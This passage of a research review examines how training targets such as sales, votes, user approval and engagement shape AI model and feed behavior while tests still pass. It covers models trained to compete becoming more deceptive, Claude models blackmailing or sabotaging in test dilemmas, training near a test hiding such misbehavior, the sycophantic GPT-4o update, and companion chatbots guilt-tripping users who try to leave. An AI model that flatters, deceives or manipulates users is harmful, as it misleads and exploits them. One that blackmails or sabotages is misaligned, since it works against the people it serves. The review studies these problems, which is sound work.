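### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies may also train a model to beat competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages about the same subject, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained each model to produce the messages that most of the audience preferred and, in their stronger method, to also predict what the audience thought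 of the messages. GPT-4o then checked each message for deception against the original product description, biography or article.

The table gives the results of the stronger method. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's 55% of the time.

| Target | Model | Gain on target | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
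| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresented products | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Engagement | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. If an evaluation allowed disinformation in up to 5% of posts, Qwen would pass both before and after training for engagement, even though its disinformation rate nearly tripled.

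The abstract makes the trade-off look larger and more consistent than this. Its headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7% relative to its starting rate.

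Llama is an exception, since it gained engagement while its disinformation fell. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. Populist rhetoric and misrepresented products again increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. So competing for an audience can make a model more deceptive, but the effect depends on the model, the audience and the kind of deception. Knowing that a company trains for engagement would be a reason to check for disinformation, but not enough to predict the result.

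### Training on cases close to the test

A developer can also make the test part of what it optimizes for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic, which tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases.

The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehavior only to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations.

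In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the assistant gave careful answers based on the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The AI faced no dilemmas of its own. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas close to the test. Although the two models scored similarly on the dilemmas, the one trained on advice had improved more widely and did better on the separate audit.

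Anthropic saw a similar pattern in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas close to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. This comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They also show that a good score can come with broad improvement, so a reader needs to know how the developer achieved the score.

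### Simulated users and model judges

Williams and colleagues used language models to play people, as did El and Zou. These simulated users don't have to be realistic to show that training on a reward can change a model's behavior without changing its benchmark scores, because the model is still rewarded for whatever they approve of. Realism matters for the further claim that real users would change a product's behavior in the same way.

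Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants. But they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating in only 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for predicting which chatbot is more popular but poor at predicting what a particular person will reward. The experiment in which 2% of users were gameable depends on differences between individuals, so its result is hard to generalize to real users.

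Small changes to a simulation can also affect its results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling simulated users to be less polite moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different category of difficulty. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that when an experimenter changes one detail about a simulated user, the model may also change its assumptions about other details, which makes it harder to tell what caused a result. The paper cites signs of this in GPT-4o-mini, the model that simulated El and Zou's audience.

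El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated gain. It supports the gain in sales for one model, but not the harm figures for elections or social media. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish a false claim once they discovered it.

The harm figures mostly come from model judges, which make mistakes. El and Zou checked their judge by hand on 20 messages for each kind of harm. The judge usually agreed with people, but it missed four of the ten messages that people considered encouragement of unsafe behavior. Twenty messages are too few to reveal an error rate of 1 or 2%, and several of the harms in the table are about that rare. Qwen's increase in misrepresented products, for example, was about four extra pitches in 1,024. Williams and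 colleagues found that their judge often did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it could see that the user was gullible. Part of the measured difference between gameable users and others may therefore come from the judge.

The warmth study is less vulnerable to these problems because its questions had known answers and the researchers checked the automatic grading against human annotations. The warmth study and the Anthropic experiments also used much larger models than the early work. But all of these models are less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, and the experiments don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as models improve.

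### Would a better test have found the difference?

In every experiment here, a better behavioral evaluation did separate the models, so one could object that the original tests were badly chosen. But some test had to separate them, because researchers can report a difference in behavior only if they can observe it. These experiments therefore can't show that two models with different targets would pass every possible test, only that both can pass a particular, reasonable one.

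The successful tests required different amounts of knowledge. D'Amour and colleagues used existing sets of distorted photographs, and Anthropic used a broad audit, so a tester could have run either without knowing how the developers had trained the models. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest errors by adding sadness and false beliefs to ordinary factual questions. An outsider could do the same, but would need a reason to try it, and would not find one in the standard tests of knowledge and refusal. El and Zou had to compare each message with its source, because a reader can't tell from a sales pitch alone that its claim about silicone is false.

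The chatbot trained on thumbs up was harder to test. GPT-4o-mini could recognize the harmful replies about therapy and politics when it judged conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler behavior in the booking and advice settings. In the booking setting, it missed this behavior even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's responses and that hiding an error from them counted as deception. The researchers still used GPT-4o-mini to measure lies and discouraged bookings as separate categories. Williams and colleagues point out that only someone with access to the training prompts can check conversations like those used in training. A tester who knew that the developer was maximizing approval could at least guess that vulnerable users and hidden failures were worth testing.

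A better test also stays useful only while the developer keeps it out of training and selection. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's dilemmas. The dilemmas were much less informative about Sonnet 4.5 than about Sonnet 4, because by then the company had trained on thousands of similar cases. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell how much of the large improvement extended beyond the test.

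## Has a product passed its tests while its target harmed users?

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It did well on OpenAI's evaluations, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI published its own account and journalists interviewed employees, so outsiders know an unusual amount about what the company rewarded and how it chose the release, though much less about how many people the update harmed.

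### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them on some users. A version that employees called HH stood out because, according to four employees, people in the test preferred its replies and were more likely to return every day.

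Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model.

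OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

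HH's good scores may have been accurate. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Passing them was evidence about how HH behaved in those situations. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. In the earlier formula, a test limits the developer's choice only if failing it rules a candidate out. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, so a candidate could become more sycophantic and still be chosen.

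### A reward for approval and a contest for return visits

Most of the evidence that the training objective contributed comes from OpenAI's own account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

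A new signal can have this effect even if the old one still penalizes flattery. Suppose that the primary signal scores a frank reply about the cereal cafe 1 point above a flattering one, and that the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented.)

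User approval had shaped GPT-4o before April. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the blogger ziyunli, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

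The evidence about the selection metric comes from the Times, which reported that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", among other things, and does not say how HH did on return visits. Neither account gives the size of HH's advantage or the weight it carried. Users also preferred HH, so OpenAI might have released it without looking at return visits. Nobody has published sycophancy scores for the rejected finalists, so it is impossible to tell how much of the sycophancy came from training and how much from selection.

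Separating these two stages also helps with a dispute about OpenAI's motives. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who accused the company of "optimizing for engagement". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, disagrees and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. He had talked to leading people who train chatbots' behavior at several companies, and he reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may well be true of the people who design reward signals, but a product team could still consider retention when it chooses between finished candidates.

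The system prompt may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) describes a comparison posted online of the prompts before and after the withdrawal. The earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

### How much harm did the update do?

OpenAI acknowledged that HH had urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behavior can endanger users' mental health. It did not publish an estimate of how many people this affected, and HH was the default for only a few days.

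Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters had no comparison group, so the total can't show how many crises ChatGPT caused or how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot. It also doesn't separate cases involving HH from those involving other versions.

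Lawsuits make stronger claims, but these are allegations, not findings. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He died two weeks before the release of HH, so that update cannot have contributed. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the case is headed for a jury. Seven suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese list of cases that cites the Associated Press. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

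The case is therefore strong evidence that a product can pass its tests even as the target its developer optimizes for makes its behavior worse, but weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

### A missing test, or tests that trail the target?

OpenAI may have lacked a sycophancy test that it could have built. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Lambert argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations. On this view, the remedy is to add the test and block releases that fail it.

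Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is less optimistic. He told Fortune that nobody can fully solve such problems yet because they are a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable. If so, a new test will catch the fault that prompted it, but training toward the same target will produce others. In the simulated booking experiment, for instance, filtering out lies led the chatbot to discourage bookings instead. OpenAI makes the milder claim that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice.

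Tests do not always trail the target. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models by 2021, and Anthropic's test existed three years before HH, so OpenAI could have measured this fault before release.

But the missing test doesn't fully explain the release either, because OpenAI's own testers had noticed a problem. The company weighed their impressions against A/B results that the flattery had probably improved. A poor sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off, but it would have guaranteed a different decision only if OpenAI had agreed beforehand to block the release over such a score. The missing test helps explain how HH reached the public, but explaining its sycophancy requires looking at the reward for approval.

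### What changed, and what did not

OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes affect both the limit and the target, but OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on user ratings or stop considering usage when it compares versions.

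GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

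Some users found the safer model cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The announcement shows that pressure to increase use continued after the sycophancy tests were in place, and that the company saw the safer model's lack of appeal as a problem. However, the Times does not report that OpenAI changed its reward signals to meet the goal, and a company can also attract users by making a chatbot faster or more accurate.

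The pressure continued in December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, including its speed, reliability and personalization, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

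The 2026 evidence about newer models is mixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in February. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *Latest about ChatGPT* links OpenAI's work on the model's tone to a backlash from users. Teasers give people a reason to send another message, so a target that rewards continued conversation could have produced them. But OpenAI doesn't give a cause, and the phrasing might have come from the model's training text. OpenAI does say in the notes that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

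A bad score on the right test does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its poor results in simulated conversations about self-harm, because it gave more weight to its experiments with live users. OpenAI used those experiments to look for undesirable replies, whereas the A/B results that favored HH measured its popularity.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

OpenAI combined many signals when it trained ChatGPT. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and AI friends, had earlier tried a much simpler target. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a reward model that predicts whether a user will keep talking:

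R(reply) = P(user continues | conversation so far, reply)

The training labels came from ordinary use. In the simplest version, a reply was labeled engaging if the user sent another message after it and a failure if the user left. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J, then generated four replies at every turn, and the app sent the one with the highest R.

Chai did not retrain GPT-J on this reward, so a tester who examined only GPT-J would have missed its effect. Suppose that 10% of its drafts pleaded with the user to stay, and that the reward model always ranked such a draft first. Users would then see one in 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of turns. (The 10% is invented.)

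Irvine and colleagues ran a 30-day A/B test on new users, comparing three versions of the reward against a baseline with no reward model. The table gives the relative changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
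| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Each of these rewards is a plausible proxy for engagement, but the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at retaining users. The abstract reports a 70% gain in conversation length alongside a retention gain of more than 30%, but conversations were only 16.8% longer in the experiment that produced the retention figure.

Chai stated its target openly, and its paper assumes that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. There is some reason to doubt this, because a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. The experiments show that a company can increase engagement by rewarding it, but they didn't measure whether users were better off. Meta now uses a similar prediction to help choose training examples for its AI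 characters.

### Replies that discourage users from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test very similar to the log-off test for the homework helper. GPT-4o played a user of six companion apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers recorded 200 replies to these goodbyes per app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. Some companions guilt-tripped the user for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm.

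The share of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The average without Flourish was 37.4%. (The abstract applies this figure to "1,200 real farewells", but the farewells were scripted, and the share across all 1,200 was 31%.)

De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's result as evidence that a company's intentions affect its product's behavior. Chai's result complicates this, because the company had published a paper about rewarding longer conversations, yet its chatbots let the simulated user go more often than those of the other four commercial apps. Chai may have changed its methods after 2023, or its reward may have lengthened conversations in ways unrelated to goodbyes. Either way, an observer who guessed each company's target from this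 test alone would probably have guessed wrong about Chai.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of a 14-fold increase applies only to the number of messages; time rose about sixfold. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

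In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the promise of one more thing. The promise, which was the most effective tactic, therefore provoked no measurable backlash. A company that selected for engagement would tend to keep it, and user complaints would give little warning. However, these were short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and 82 extra seconds is not in itself a serious harm.

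Two follow-ups from 2026 examined companion apps in more detail. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi before and after paying for a subscription. All five apps used manipulative design to increase engagement or spending, and the researchers counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. Much of the manipulative design was in the interface, such as Linky's daily tasks and slot-machine games, which an evaluation of the chatbot's replies would miss.

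Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions' messages coaxed people to keep talking and claimed that the companions needed their care. One companion responded with a suicide threat when a user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common such replies are, but unlike the scripted farewells, these came from relationships that real users had chosen to start.

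## How much does the choice of objective change what happens to people?

The companion studies show that a chatbot can delay people who want to leave, but not whether those people would have been better off with a product built for another purpose. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions and measure how the people fare as well as what the product outputs. They have done this with social media feeds and, more recently, with chatbots. Most of the differences they found are small, and several experiments found no difference in some of the outcomes that most worry the public, such as hostility between political parties.

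### How an effect can escape a test of outputs

Many behavioral evaluations judge one output at a time, as AILuminate does, and some effects on people are invisible at that scale.

An effect may build up over months. A student loses almost nothing if the homework helper writes out one complete solution, but if it does so every evening for a year, the student may reach the exam unable to solve a problem alone, even though every reply was correct and polite.

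The effect may also depend on who receives the output. A plan for a 24-hour fast is unremarkable for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. A grader who sees only the text has to give the plan the same label in both cases.

Other effects appear only across a population. Suppose a feed ranks angry posts slightly above calm ones. No post breaks a rule, but writers learn that anger brings them readers, so they write angrier posts. Eventually even people who have turned the ranking off see angrier posts, because other people's writing has changed.

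Testers can partly deal with the first two problems by simulating long conversations and giving each simulated user a history. The third is harder to simulate because it comes from how people respond to one another.

### Two rankings of the same tweets

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees, provide the cleanest evidence. Researchers can change the ranking objective while keeping the pool of permitted posts the same, so content rules can't explain any difference in outcomes. In the earlier formula, this changes U but not the constraint on T.

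In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American users of Twitter, now X. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants read these tweets in random order and rated how angry each author seemed and whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also rated how the tweet made them feel about the two political sides.

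The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary:

d = (average under one ranking − average under the other) ÷ standard deviation

If the ratings follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a randomly chosen rating from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If d is 0.5, it is above about 64% of the time.

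Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking selected tweets with more anger (d = 0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the tweets it selected, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). They slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets across all topics, but valued its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. A company that selects for time spent could therefore choose a different feed for the same person than a company that selects for what users say they want.

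Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the second kind. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. Polarization, measured by readers' feelings about the two sides, did not differ significantly between the feeds. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

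These are causal findings about what a ranking selects and how people react to a tweet just after reading it. The researchers did not measure lasting changes in attitudes, and nobody used the simulated feed. Twitter's content rules applied equally to all three rankings. Enforcing such rules can keep the worst posts out of every feed, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining posts a person sees first.

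### Reordering a feed for a week

To measure effects that outlast a single tweet, researchers have to change the feed people actually use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). After three days with no change, a browser extension reordered the treated participants' feeds for a week. A language model scored every political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

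In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, it added more flagged posts from other participants' feeds, so only the first experiment kept the pool of posts exactly the same.

Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American attitudes, but the extension had to cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% to produce the warming.

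People's anger and sadness while scrolling fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 when they saw fewer flagged posts, and rose by a similar amount when they saw more. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief.

The experiment also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. This might mean that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing engagement, but the estimates were imprecise. People who saw more flagged posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

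### Why switching an algorithm off may show nothing

The best-known null results come from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, and they published the results in 2023. These users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change, even after three months. A related experiment on exposure to politically like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

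*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether switching an algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Those who had been using the other feed had to switch. The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

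| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

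The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their chronological feeds if they later switched it off. This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes, since they turned off an algorithm that people had already been using.

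Another possible explanation is that the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it and may respond differently to political posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also changed more than the objective. X's algorithm adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds draw on different sets of posts. The results therefore don't show whether the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement or from some other part of the algorithm.

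None of these experiments could measure the population effect described earlier. As Milli and colleagues point out about the Meta study, a ranking algorithm can change what people write. But if researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm, and both groups in the experiment read those posts.

### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known early chatbot trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

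Participants spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because of the random assignment, the extra time with voice is a causal effect of the version. The more engaging design did not make people worse off on average. Compared with text users who spent the same amount of time, users of the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. (This second comparison is less secure, because it adjusts for time spent, which the version itself had changed.)

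The finding that attracted the most attention is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who started at the same level. Heavy use might have caused this, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could also have made a participant both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

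On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

A comparison group can overturn an intuitive conclusion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

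### Advice that takes the user's side

The trials on sycophancy bear more directly on objectives, because training on user approval is known to increase sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done. On Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

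In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real dispute and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what the person had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Approving replies had larger effects there, raising people's sense of being in the right by 1.6 to 2.1 points and lowering their willingness to make amends by 1.0 to 1.3.

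People also rated the approving chatbot's replies higher and said they were more likely to return to it (by 0.61 points in the live experiment). A developer who selected for ratings or return visits would therefore tend to keep the version that made people less willing to apologize.

These effects are causal, but they come from comparing approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral replies, because people often took them as approval, so part of the difference may come from being criticized rather than flattered. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologized.

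*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both the missing comparison and the short duration. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second model call to remove any validating language left in the replies.

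People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). They still preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

Only one of the trial's four primary outcomes, the preference for advice, showed a significant effect. The sycophantic chatbot did not measurably change how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or their tendency to rate themselves above others. It also did not reduce the time they spent with other people. Participants felt better after talking to it than the neutral group did after its conversations, but the trial found no difference in overall emotional well-being. The differences it did find may be larger than in ordinary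 use, because the researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

The effects on the primary outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. This counts against the idea that only vulnerable users are affected. But a trial of this size would include only one or two people from a group that makes up 0.1% of users, so it can't show what sycophancy does to someone in a psychotic episode.

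In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions for a few turns each, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### After the twentieth conversation

A developer that compares versions for a week or less, as Slingshot AI and Meta do, may also choose one that users would like less after a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who had short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

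The researchers changed how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity. A multiplier set the vector's strength. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

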